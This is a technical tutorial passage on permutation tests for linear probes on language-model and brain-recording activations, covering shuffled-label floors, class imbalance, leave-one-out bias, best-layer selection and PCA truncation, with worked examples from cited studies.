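In the invented example, suppose the researcher fixed the layer in advance and 3 of 200 shuffles score 0.58 or more. The p-value is (1 + 3)/(200 + 1) = 4/201, or about 0.020, whereas b/B would give 0.015. Shuffles that tie with the real score count towards b. Ties are common because accuracy on 200 statements moves in steps of 0.005. If two of the three shuffles scored exactly 0.58, leaving them out would wrongly halve the p-value to 2/201.

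A count of 3 in 200 is compatible with a π from about 0.3% to 4.3%, so another 200 shuffles could give a noticeably different p-value. The test is still valid with 200 shuffles, but a researcher whose result is close to a threshold should run more. The p-value of 4/201 holds only because the layer was fixed in advance. A researcher who picks the best of 32 layers must repeat that choice in every shuffle. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* compared ten settings and likewise kept the highest of the ten accuracies from each shuffle.

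### Two hundred shuffles on values-conflict prompts

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used the full procedure to study how Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, responds to requests slightly at odds with its trained values. By majority vote, five other language models labelled its responses to 42 of 100 such prompts as "derails", which here mostly meant that it asked for clarification instead of answering. The probe was trained to predict a derail from the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

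Jalal-Kamali used unreduced activations with 8,192 entries each. With only 100 examples, the result depends entirely on the held-out score and its floor. Jalal-Kamali used stratified five-fold cross-validation, chose the L2 penalty in an inner cross-validation, and scored the probes by balanced accuracy. At every fourth layer, the study repeated this procedure on 200 label shuffles and applied Phipson and Smyth's formula.

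Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 to layer 76 it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, with a peak of 0.866. At every layer tested from layer 4 onwards, it was above the shuffled-label floor. From layer 16 onwards, the real score was higher than all 200 shuffled scores, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005.

Jalal-Kamali makes no such claim for layer 0, although that layer's score of 0.63 would normally look significant. It is about 2.6 standard errors above 0.5 if each prediction counts as an independent guess. The lack of a claim suggests that the shuffled scores at that layer varied more than independent guesses would.

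From layer 16 onwards, the p-values are all 1/201, the lowest value possible with 200 shuffles, although the scores differ. The p-values therefore can't show which of these layers has the strongest relation, and the size of the effect has to be judged from the scores. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, reached the same limit when probing five models for the psychological state that a sentence expresses, on a continuous scale and in seven ordered tiers, with 200 shuffles each. All ten p-values were 0.00498 (1/201), while the variance explained on the continuous scale ranged from 63% to 79%.

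Beating the floor also did not show that the 70B model's activations contained anything specific to its own behaviour. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that had not produced the responses, and that probe reached 0.72. This is probably because derails follow ambiguous prompts, and any competent model represents ambiguity. The probe on the 70B model plateaus 14 points higher, but part of that gap may exist because the larger model represents the same prompts in more detail.

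To test whether the model used the information, Jalal-Kamali changed its activations along one direction. This direction was the average activation for derails minus the average for other responses, computed on half of the prompts. On the other 50 prompts, the model derailed 40% of the time with no change, 0% with a strong push against the direction, and 86% with a strong push along it. Removing the direction from all layers cut derails from 21 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves swapped roles. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. This evidence is much stronger than the p-value of 0.005, and shuffling labels could not have provided it.

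### One hundred shuffles on brain recordings

The floor can be far wider than in Jalal-Kamali's later layers. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested whether large pretrained models of EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) carry information about disease. Label shuffling was one of four controls. The others compared the models with stronger handcrafted features, untrained copies of the same networks, and models further trained on scrambled labels.

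One task was to tell seizures from other activity in four-second segments from 23 children with epilepsy. Zare took 512 features per segment from a model called REVE, reduced them to 200 principal components, and trained a logistic probe on all patients but one, leaving out each in turn. Zare then shuffled the labels 100 times, each time repeating the PCA, scaling and probe training within every training fold. The AUROC was 0.793 with the real labels. With shuffled labels, it had a mean of 0.502 and a standard deviation of 0.010.

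Another task was to tell Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia in 59 people. For this control, Zare averaged each person's REVE features into one vector of 38,912 entries and used no PCA. The real AUROC was 0.670, against a shuffled mean of 0.517 and a standard deviation of 0.106. Since p was 0.0990, or 10/101, nine of the 100 shuffles must have scored at least as high as the real labels. On this evidence, shuffled labels would reach 0.670 about one time in ten, even though that score is well above the nominal chance level of 0.5.

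| Task and model | Real AUROC | Shuffled mean ± SD | b (of 100) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or other activity, REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, REVE | 0.860 | 0.507 ± 0.114 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 1 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 9 | 0.0990 |
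| All three groups, REVE | 0.805 | 0.490 ± 0.068 | 0 | 0.0099 |

The floor's spread depends largely on how many labels there are to shuffle. The seizure data have 9,712 segments, each with its own label, and Zare shuffled these labels within each patient. The dementia data have one diagnosis per person. BIOT, another pretrained model, was scored on 11,267 segments for the two dementias, but all of a person's segments received the same shuffled diagnosis, so the spread was almost as wide as for 59 averaged vectors.

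The two rows for Alzheimer's and frontotemporal dementia come from different analyses, so they do not show that BIOT is the better model. REVE's main result on this task was an AUROC of 0.767 on individual segments. The shuffles used averaged vectors, so their p-value of 0.099 does not apply to that result.

The shuffles showed that the probe's performance on the seizure task depended on the real labels, but not that pretraining on brain recordings made it better than simpler methods. An untrained copy of REVE with random weights reached 0.691, far above the trained model's floor. When Zare compared REVE with a stronger classifier on handcrafted features, the 95% interval for REVE's advantage ran from −0.4 to 11.2 percentage points, which includes zero.

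### Why one shuffle is not a test

In every row of Zare's table, the shuffled mean is within 0.02 of 0.5, but the standard deviation ranges from 0.010 to 0.114. A score of 0.67 would be about 17 standard deviations above the shuffled mean for the seizure task, but about 1.4 for REVE on the two dementias. Readers couldn't distinguish these cases from the shuffled mean alone.

The same problem is worse with a single shuffle. Even if the real score is higher, the p-value is (1 + 0)/(1 + 1) = 0.5, because a real score with no signal behind it would beat one shuffled score half the time. Averaging five shuffles gives a better estimate of the floor's centre, but the real score comes from one run and should be compared with the spread of single shuffled runs. Using the standard error of the average instead makes the real score look more unusual than it is. If single shuffled scores have a standard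 deviation of 0.10, the average of five has a standard error of only 0.045.

A few shuffles are still useful as a sanity check. If they score 0.80 on balanced classes, something is probably wrong with the code or the data. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of what language models encode early in training, reports that probes fitted to shuffled labels stay below 0.56. This result makes gross errors less likely. It is also reassuring enough if the probe scores 0.95 on the real labels, but if it scores 0.58, the reader would need to know how many shuffles there were and how their scores were spread.

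### Accuracy as a test statistic

A permutation test works with any score, and some scores detect a real relation more often than others. Rosenblatt and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor choice if the aim is only to find out whether two classes differ. They compared it with statistics based on the distance between the class averages, such as Hotelling's T²:

T² ∝ (x̄₁ − x̄₀)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₀)

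Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the average feature vectors of the two classes, and Σ̂ is the estimated covariance of the features within each class. T² is large when the averages are far apart relative to the variation around them. Computing it requires no folds or classifier. Σ̂ becomes unreliable when there are many features for the number of examples, so the researchers also used versions of T² that simplify or shrink Σ̂.

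In their basic simulation, each dataset had 40 examples and 23 features, and the two classes differed by the same small amount in every feature. They ran 1,000 datasets at each signal strength, with 300 shuffles per test. All the tests had false-positive rates below 5%, but those based on class averages, particularly the versions for many features, detected a moderate difference more often than those based on accuracy. Accuracy also did worse on real brain scans. About 200 people had each heard 20 human voices and 20 other sounds, and the researchers looked for small brain regions whose activity differed between the two. A test based on averages found 1,232 regions, while one based on a linear classifier's five-fold accuracy found 441, of which 399 were among the 1,232.

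This is partly because accuracy is coarse. With 40 examples it changes in steps of 2.5 percentage points, and a barely correct prediction counts as much as a clearly correct one. In the extreme case, training accuracy on high-dimensional data is 100% for the real labels and for every shuffle, so the test can never detect anything. Breaking ties at random helped only a little, however, so coarseness isn't the only cause. Cross-validation also trains each classifier on only part of the data, and a penalty that suits prediction may be too strong for detection.

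The researchers acknowledge that the simulations somewhat favour the averages-based tests, because the simulated classes differed in exactly the way those tests are designed to detect. When the difference lay along directions in which the features varied little, neither kind of test was clearly better.

The choice of statistic depends on the claim. A test on the averages is often better for finding out whether activations differ at all between true and false statements. A decodability claim, though, is that a particular kind of probe can predict the label, and Rosenblatt and colleagues accept that no other statistic can replace accuracy for testing whether a given predictor can extract the information. In that case they recommend a smoother estimate of accuracy, made by training on many samples drawn with replacement and testing on the examples left out. AUROC is also finer than accuracy.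 On the 200 statements, accuracy has 201 possible values, while pooled AUROC has 10,001 even without ties.

Low sensitivity matters most when a probe fails to beat its floor. Suppose the shuffled accuracies on 200 statements have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.035, and a researcher's procedure has a true accuracy of 0.55 with the same spread. The score must reach about 0.558 to be significant at the 5% level, which happens only about 40% of the time, so the researcher would usually miss a relation that exists.

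## Why do shuffled labels sometimes score above or below chance?

With 100 true and 100 false statements, nominal chance is 50%. Shuffled labels can score above or below nominal chance if the classes are unequal, the examples are few, the folds are badly balanced, or the researcher reports only the best of many layers.

### Unequal classes

Suppose that 160 of the 200 statements are true. Every shuffle keeps the 160 "true" labels, so a probe can score well by answering "true" most of the time. If it answers "true" for a share q of the statements, regardless of their labels, its expected accuracy is

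0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

This gives 0.68 for q = 0.8 and 0.80 for q = 1. A strong penalty pushes the probe towards q = 1 because it shrinks the weights but not b, and b alone can make the probe predict the same class every time. An accuracy of 0.78 on the real labels would then be about the same as the shuffled-label baseline, despite being well above 50%.

The same problem arises with more classes. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) tried to decode brain recordings of people imagining speech. One task had three conditions, so nominal chance was 0.333. They used equal numbers of trials from each condition because a classifier could otherwise have reached an accuracy of 0.4035 by always choosing the most common one.

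Balanced accuracy and AUROC, if computed within each fold, bring the centre of the floor back to 0.5. They don't undo the loss of information from having few examples of one class. Balanced accuracy gives half its weight to the 40 false statements, so for a probe that answers at random its standard deviation is ½√(0.25/160 + 0.25/40) = 0.044, compared with 0.035 for two classes of 100. For AUROC, the standard deviation of a random ranking is

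√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)),

where n₁ and n₀ are the class sizes. It rises from 0.041 with 100 and 100 to 0.051 with 160 and 40.

### Few examples

Even when shuffled-label scores average to chance, individual scores can be far from it. The accuracy of 200 independent guesses on balanced classes has a standard deviation of √(0.25/200) = 0.035. This counting noise accounts for most of the error that Varoquaux measured. Guessing reaches 0.58 or more about 1.4% of the time. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* reports that accuracy over 200 trials must be above 56%, 58% or 61% to be significant at the 0.05, 0.01 or 0.001 level.

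With 20 statements, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of 0.11 and reaches 70% about 6% of the time. Similarly, Combrisson and Jerbi found that several kinds of classifier reached accuracies as high as 70% on small datasets with uninformative labels. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites this result as a warning to psychiatric researchers.

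These calculations treat the predictions as independent. If the correctness of any two predictions has an average correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the accuracy becomes

√((0.25/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

Even a small ρ matters because it is an average over all pairs. Suppose the 200 statements are 100 facts in two phrasings each, and the probe always gets both phrasings right or both wrong. Each prediction is then perfectly correlated with one of the other 199 and uncorrelated with the rest, so ρ is 1/199, or about 0.005. This raises the standard deviation from 0.035 to 0.050, the same as for 100 independent predictions.

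Cross-validation can create such correlations even when no examples are related. If a shuffle happens to match some pattern in the activations, all five probes can learn that pattern and score well on their test folds. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* simulated brain scans made entirely of random noise. The average accuracy was 50%, but accuracies of 60–70% were not unlikely. Binomial tests and t-tests produced far too many false positives because both assume independent results.

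The widening can also be negligible. In Adeika and Osuagwu's main dataset, 15 people each completed 400 trials, imagining one of five phrases in each trial. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores was 0.0088 above their mean, compared with about 0.0085 for 6,000 independent guesses among five phrases. Measuring the spread by shuffling is safer than calculating it from a formula, because the amount of widening is hard to predict.

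### Below chance with leave-one-out

Scores can also fall systematically below chance. For example, a classifier that ignores the activations and always predicts the more common label in its training data scores 0% in leave-one-out cross-validation on five true and five false statements. Holding out a true statement leaves four true and five false ones, so the classifier predicts "false", and holding out a false statement makes it predict "true". The score is 0% for the real labels and for every shuffle.

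AUROC has the same weakness when the researcher pools predictions across folds. If the classifier outputs the share of true statements in its training data, every true statement gets a score of 4/9 and every false one gets 5/9. Every true statement then ranks below every false one, so the AUROC is 0.

A logistic probe behaves partly like this classifier, because b follows the share of true statements in the training data. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* tested the effect on datasets of about 250 examples with 20 random features and random labels. The pooled AUROC of L2-penalised logistic regression averaged 0.23, where chance is 0.5. It was 0 with the strongest penalties and 0.48 with the weakest. Under a strong penalty, the raw score is little more than b, so even a tiny shift in b determines the ranking. Random forests, which tended less to predict the training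 average, scored 0.48.

The bias also affects real labels when the signal is weak. The researchers took 49 public datasets, cut each to 50 examples, and kept only the first two principal components. The median leave-one-out AUROC was 0.73, but a quarter of the datasets scored 0.06 or less. They then also removed one training example of the class opposite to the test example, so that every training set had the same proportion of each class. The median rose only to 0.77, but the lower quartile rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

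### What balanced folds cure

Exact stratification gives every fold the same class proportions, and in the simulations it brought the average AUROC back to 0.50. Approximate stratification can leave the average below chance. When 10% of the examples were in one class and each test fold held five examples, no fold could match that proportion, and the average stayed below 0.45.

With five larger folds, the share of derails differs only slightly between folds. Jalal-Kamali's 42 derails and 58 other responses can't be divided equally into five folds of 20, so two folds would have nine derails and three would have eight. A probe whose raw scores followed only the share of derails in its training data would then have a pooled AUROC of 0.475, compared with 0 for leave-one-out.

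The bias returns if the researcher stratifies the folds on the real labels and reuses them for every shuffle. In the invented example, a classifier that predicts the more common training label would then average about 0.44 on the shuffled labels, but 0.50 on the real labels if it broke ties at random. The shuffled-label baseline would be too low for a fair comparison.

When every shuffle leaves 20 "true" and 20 "false" labels in each fold, the average accuracy across all possible shuffles is exactly 0.5. Flipping every label in the test fold turns any shuffle into another, equally probable one. The training labels stay the same, so the probe makes the same predictions. If it got 24 of 40 correct before the flip, it gets 16 correct after, for an average of 20.

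Individual shuffles can still score well below 0.5. The yes-or-no feature from the previous section, which divides the 200 statements into two groups of 100, shows how. Suppose that a shuffle puts exactly 50 "true" labels in each group, so that the feature is useless, and that each fold has 20 statements from each group. If a test fold has 12 "true" labels in the first group and 8 in the second, the other four folds together have 38 in the first and 42 in the second. The probe learns to answer "true" for the second group and "false" for the first, and gets only 16 of the 40 test statements right. If the first-group counts in the five folds are 12, 8, 11, 9 and 10, the probes get 88 of the 200 right, an accuracy of 0.44.

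Shuffles that create a clear accidental relation between labels and activations score above 0.5, and those that create almost none tend to score below it. The distribution of shuffled scores can therefore be lopsided even though its average is correct. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) described this asymmetry in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*. In small datasets with weak effects, some accuracies were far below chance, while the most common value was above it. They attributed the low scores to the same opposition between training and test averages.

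Etzel (2016), in a blog post on *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, reproduced the effect with 12 examples per class and three folds. In one fold, the class averages were in opposite order in the training and test data, and the classifier got one of eight test examples right. Etzel considers this a plausible explanation for below-chance results, which in her experience tend to occur when a study has little power. But she found some of the paper's shuffled distributions oddly shaped and wondered about the shuffling scheme. The mechanism is therefore more certain than how lopsided a shuffled distribution should be. Counting the shuffles that score at or above the real score doesn't require knowing the shape, unlike using a cut-off based on the mean and standard deviation.

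### Does a low floor make the p-value too small?

Adeika and Osuagwu used a penalised logistic classifier on brain-signal power in six frequency bands. They shuffled the labels within each person 200 times and reran the analysis.

| Task | Tested on | Real accuracy | Nominal chance | Shuffled mean | Shuffled 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining speech or resting, 5 seconds apart | A new person | 0.6475 | 0.500 | 0.4988 | 0.5133 |
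| Resting or preparing to imagine speech | A new person | 0.6646 | 0.500 | 0.4996 | 0.5163 |
| Three conditions | The same people | 0.6065 | 0.333 | 0.3317 | 0.3453 |
| Five imagined phrases | The same people | 0.3147 | 0.200 | 0.1969 | 0.2057 |

The shuffled mean was almost exactly at chance when the test data came from a new person, but slightly below chance when the training and test data came from the same person. Across 40 further two-class analyses that trained and tested on the same person, it averaged 0.4910.

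Class balance probably explains the difference. Shuffling within each person doesn't change that person's class counts, so when the test data come from someone else, the share of each class in the training and test sets stays fixed. In the two same-person tasks in the table, the test data were a separate session or an unbroken block of trials. Shuffling can put too many labels of one class into the test data, which leaves too few for training.

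Adeika and Osuagwu conclude that the permutation p-values for the same-person analyses are too small. They therefore judge significance by binomial thresholds and tests across participants, and use the shuffles only to check that the analysis doesn't find a signal where there is none.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the low mean alone. If the real labels are unrelated to the recordings and exchangeable with the shuffled ones, whatever lowers the shuffled scores lowers the real score equally. The real score's expected value for the five phrases is then also 0.1969, and it exceeds 0.2057 only about 5% of the time. The p-value depends on the real score's rank among the shuffled scores, which doesn't change when all the scores shift together. In the leave-one-out example with ten statements, every shuffle scores 0%, the lowest possible score. The real labels also score 0%, so every shuffle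 ties with them and the p-value is 1.

Their conclusion would be right if the real labels had an advantage over the shuffled ones. If the experiment had equal numbers of each class in every block, for example, shuffling the labels would often upset that balance. If real labels unrelated to the activations scored 0.500 on average and shuffled ones scored 0.491, both with a standard deviation of 0.035, a test at the 5% level would give false positives about 8% of the time.

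This may apply to the three-condition task, because Adeika and Osuagwu balanced the conditions within each session but shuffled within each person. If they balanced before shuffling, the comparison unfairly favored the real labels. Shuffling within sessions would remove this bias and make the expected shuffled accuracy exactly one third. The bias is too small to matter here, since the shuffled mean is 0.002 below chance and the real score is 0.26 above the 95th percentile.

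Exchangeability can also fail without moving the mean of the floor, so the mean can't show whether a p-value is valid. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, warn that shuffling trial by trial gives p-values that are too small when the trials fall into subclasses, such as several trials from each person. To judge a p-value, a reader therefore needs to know which labels the researcher shuffled and within what groups.

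### The best of many layers

In the invented example, the researcher ran the probe at 32 layers and reported the highest accuracy, 0.58. The previous section's p-value of 0.020 assumed a layer fixed in advance. For 32 independent scores with a normal distribution, the expected maximum is 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. With shuffled labels, the best layer would therefore average

0.5 + 2.07 × 0.0354 ≈ 0.573.

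A score of 0.58 is hardly above that. A single layer reaches it by chance about 1.4% of the time, but the probability that at least one of 32 independent layers does is 1 − 0.986³², or about 36%. To be significant at the 5% level, the best of the 32 would need an accuracy of about 0.61.

Real layers are not independent. In most language models, each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. The researcher also uses the same labels at every layer, and a shuffle that happens to suit one layer will probably suit the next. If every two layers' scores have a correlation of r, the expected best score is

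0.5 + 2.07 × 0.0354 × √(1 − r).

For r = 0.8 this is 0.533, and it would be 0.5 if all the layers had identical scores. The researcher rarely knows r, which also varies between pairs of layers.

Medical question-answering probes show both the selection effect and the correlation. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained logistic probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. It probed every second layer of four language models, training on 400 textbook-style questions and testing on another 100, each written in four styles. Each test question had one correct and one incorrect answer, giving 200 test items per style.

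As a check, they shuffled the training labels and retrained the probes. Averaged over all layers, models and styles, the AUROC was 0.488. The best layers scored higher:

| Model | Layers probed | Lowest best-layer AUROC of the four styles | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.509 | 0.540 | 0.557 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 0.497 | 0.554 | 0.592 |
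| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 0.537 | 0.560 | 0.612 |

If the shuffled probes were scored on the same 200 items, a random AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.041, and the best of 13 to 17 independent layers would average about 0.57. The averages in the table are close to that. Even 0.622 isn't surprising as the highest of 240 scores (60 layers in four styles), since the maximum of 240 independent random scores would average about 0.61. Shuffling only the training labels can also widen the spread of scores, because a probe's direction may partly align with the real truth direction by chance.

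The lowest value, 0.497, is the clearest sign that the layers' scores are correlated. It was the best score among Qwen's 14 layers on questions written in a patient's style, so all 14 scored below 0.5. If the scores were independent and equally likely to fall above or below 0.5, this would happen once in 16,384 times.

Mishra and colleagues also used the test items to choose the best layer for the real labels. Their real scores, which average 0.71 to 0.77 depending on the model, should therefore be compared with the shuffled best-layer averages of 0.54 to 0.57, not with 0.488. The gap is smaller with this comparison but still wide. For a probe with a real AUROC of 0.60, the choice of comparison could change the conclusion.

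The remedy is to pick the best layer within every shuffle. The researcher shuffles the labels once, runs the five-fold probe at all 32 layers on those labels, and records only the highest score. Repeating this 200 times gives 200 best-layer scores to compare with 0.58. If 47 of them are at least that high, the p-value is 48/201, or 0.24. This takes 32,000 probe fits, the same number as running 200 separate shuffles at each layer.

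Every layer must receive the same shuffled labels. If each layer had its own shuffle, the scores would lose the correlation between real layers, and the highest score would usually be too high. With r = 0.8, the best-layer floor would average 0.573 instead of 0.533, and the test would miss real effects. If shuffled scores vary much more in some layers than in others, most of the highest scores will come from those layers. In that case, the researcher can convert each score to its rank within its own layer before picking the best.

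Multiplying each layer's p-value by 32 also corrects for choosing the best layer, but it ignores the correlation between layers and needs many more shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 32/201, or about 0.16, so no layer could be significant at the 0.05 level. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 639 shuffles, whereas the best-layer method can give a p-value as low as 1/201 with 200.

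## How does reducing the activations change the score and its floor?

The probe in the invented example uses 20 features instead of 4,096 entries. With so few weights it can fit far fewer arbitrary labellings, but this doesn't lower the shuffled-label floor. The floor consists of held-out scores, and no probe can predict shuffled labels it has not seen. The reduction does change how well the probe predicts the real labels, how much its score varies, and how long the shuffles take.

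### Fitting shuffled labels

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. Take n points in d dimensions, placed so that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. There are 2ⁿ ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of these that a flat boundary can separate is

N(n, d) = 2 × [binom(n − 1, 0) + binom(n − 1, 1) + … + binom(n − 1, d)],

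where binom(a, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of a. For the four corners of a square, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The other two give diagonally opposite corners the same label.

When d is at least n − 1, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so a flat boundary can separate every labelling. Each probe in the invented example trains on 160 statements, for which the formula gives these shares:

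| Dimensions | Share of labellings that a flat boundary can separate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| 64 | 0.9% |
| 79 | 50% |
| 100 | 99.96% |
| 159 or more | 100% |

Shuffling produces only labellings with about as many "true" labels as "false" ones, but separable labellings in 20 dimensions are still very rare among these. Even if all the separable labellings had exactly 80 of each label, they would make up only about 3 × 10⁻²² of the labellings with that balance.

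A probe on the full activations can fit every shuffle of the labels perfectly, while a probe on 20 components almost never can. The smaller probe still picks up accidental patterns. If fitted by least squares, it would label about 65% of the shuffled training statements correctly.

Reducing the activations to 20 components lowers the average training accuracy on shuffled labels from 100% to about 65%, but the average accuracy on held-out statements stays at 50%. The previous section's proof that balanced shuffles average exactly 50% holds for any number of features.

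The spread of the shuffled scores can change with the number of components, though. With the single yes-or-no feature from the earlier examples, shuffled scores reached 0.58 about 3.4% of the time, compared with 1.4% for independent guesses. The researcher should therefore recompute the floor whenever the number of components changes.

### The price of extra dimensions

Reduction can raise the real score because every additional weight is another number to estimate from the same 160 statements. A simplified model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose there are k features, each with independent noise of variance 1, and the averages of the two classes are a distance 2m apart. The best possible linear rule then has an accuracy of Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that uses the difference between the two class averages in n training examples as its weights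 has an accuracy of about

Φ( m / √(1 + k/(n m²)) ).

The term k/(n m²) is the total estimation error in the weights relative to the signal. For m = 1, the best possible accuracy is 84%. With 160 training statements, a probe on all 4,096 features reaches 58%, while a probe on 20 features that contain the whole difference between the classes reaches 83%.

The accuracy depends on how much of the squared distance between the class averages the 20 features retain. It is 74% if they retain 50% and 55% if they retain 5%. In this model, the reduction improves accuracy as long as they retain more than about 9%.

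Large probes do better on real activations than in this model, because real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 4,096 directions and a penalty limits the damage from badly estimated weights. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones in two small language models. They used PCA partly because a linear classifier can trivially separate so few examples in so many dimensions. Yet they found no significant overfitting in eight-fold cross-validation without PCA, so the probe generalised from the real labels even though it could have fitted any others.

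Fewer weights also make the probe less dependent on which statements it trains on, so its score varies less from sample to sample. The gain is limited because most of the variation comes from the small number of test examples, as Varoquaux's simulations showed.

The saving in computing time is more dependable. In the toxicity study, reducing the activations to five components made training about 40 times faster for one model and 57 times faster for the other. This matters little to a researcher who trains only five probes, but a great deal to one who runs 200 shuffles at 32 layers, which requires 32,000 probes at five per shuffle at each layer.

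### Truncation and shrinkage

PCA first rotates the activations, so that the new axes point along the directions of greatest variation, and then drops all but the first k axes. The rotation alone has no effect on a probe with an L2 penalty. If R is a rotation matrix, then

(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x and ‖Rw‖ = ‖w‖.

Every probe on the original activations has a matching probe on the rotated ones with the same raw scores and the same penalty, so the two training problems have the same minimum and lead to the same predictions. An L1 penalty, like the one in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, behaves differently because rotation can change the sum of the absolute weights.

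If the researcher keeps all 159 components, the most that 160 training activations allow, the probe makes exactly the same predictions as a probe on the full activations, provided the penalty leaves out b, as is usual. A weight along any other direction would increase the penalty without changing the score of any training statement, so the best probe on the full activations has no such weight. In the toxicity study, each probe trained on 56 sentences, so the limit was 55 components.

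PCA can thus change the result only by dropping components or rescaling them. Some researchers whiten the components, dividing each by its standard deviation. This makes the L2 penalty treat directions with little variation the same as those with a lot.

The penalty also suppresses low-variance directions, but gradually. While the predicted probabilities are near 0.5, a direction with variance v keeps roughly v/(v + 4λ) of the weight it would have without the penalty. PCA keeps either all of a direction's weight or none of it. The table compares a fairly strong penalty of λ = 1 with PCA that drops every component with a variance below 10.

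| Variance along the direction | Weight left by the penalty | Weight left by PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 100% |
| 25 | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0% |

With the common setting C = 1 and 160 training statements, λ is 0.00625, so the penalty halves the weight of a direction whose variance is 0.025. After scaling, the 4,096 entries have a total variance of 4,096, which averages about 26 for each of the 159 directions. The penalty is therefore very weak for most directions, at least until the weights grow large and the approximation fails. In a pipeline that combines scaling, PCA and C = 1, the choice of k limits the probe much more than the penalty does.

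In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) treated an L2 penalty and PCA as alternatives. One of their methods fit a logistic regression to the full activations and tuned the penalty. Another applied PCA, tuned the number of components, and fit a logistic regression with no penalty. The penalty is safer if the researcher doesn't know which directions carry the label, because the probe can still use a strong signal on a low-variance direction that PCA would drop.

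### A label that PCA removes

A simple example shows how much information about the label truncation can destroy. Suppose each activation has two entries. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to the label. The second is 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.125. A boundary at zero on the second entry is four standard deviations from each class average, so a probe that uses this boundary labels 99.997% of statements correctly.

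The first entry has a variance of 100 and the second 0.27, so the first principal component points almost exactly along the first entry and explains 99.7% of the variance. If the researcher keeps only this component, the probe's expected accuracy drops from nearly perfect to 50%.

The shuffled-label floor for one component is also centred on 50%, so the real score would look like a shuffled score. This would correctly indicate that the remaining feature is unrelated to the label, but a researcher who concluded that the label is absent from the activations would be wrong. With C = 1 and 160 training statements, an L2-penalised probe on both entries would keep about 91% of the weight on the second entry, by the formula above, and would separate the classes almost perfectly.

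Scaling both entries to a variance of 1 before PCA helps in this example. The principal directions then lie at 45 degrees to the axes, so the first component mixes the entries equally. A probe on that component alone would have an accuracy of about 83%.

But scaling helps here only because the label lies along one of the entries. If the same data is rotated by 45 degrees, each entry contains equal parts of the informative and the irrelevant direction. Both entries then have the same variance, so scaling divides them by the same number, and the first component is again the irrelevant direction. A language model may not represent a label along a single entry, so scaling does not reliably protect against truncation.

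The more reliable benefit of scaling is that it stops a few entries from dominating the components. Suppose that 3 of the 4,096 entries have a standard deviation of 50 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Without scaling, those three account for 65% of the total variance, and the first three components would be little more than copies of them. After scaling, they account for 0.07%. However, scaling also gives an entry that hardly varies, perhaps only because of rounding errors, as much weight as any other.

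The balance between true and false statements also affects whether PCA keeps a label. If the class averages are a distance D apart and a share q of the statements is true, the difference between the classes adds q(1 − q)D² to the variance along the line joining the averages. This is 0.25D² when half the statements are true, but about 0.05D² when only 5% are. PCA is therefore more likely to drop a rare label than a common one, even if the model represents both equally clearly.

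A probe on k components can fail to beat its floor for several reasons. The activations at that layer may not contain the label at all. They may contain it along directions that PCA dropped, or within the k components but in a pattern that no flat boundary can separate. Or a linear rule on the k components may work, but too weakly to detect with the number of examples available. The shuffles can't distinguish these cases, because in all of them the score on the real labels can fall within the range of shuffled-label scores.

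If a probe on the reduced activations doesn't beat its floor, the obvious next step is to train a penalised probe on the full activations. If that probe clearly beats its own floor, the information about the label probably lies outside the first k components. If it also fails, the researcher still can't tell whether the label is absent, encoded nonlinearly or encoded weakly. A positive result on the reduced activations also holds for the full activations, because a linear rule on k components is also a linear rule on the full activation.

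### How many components to keep

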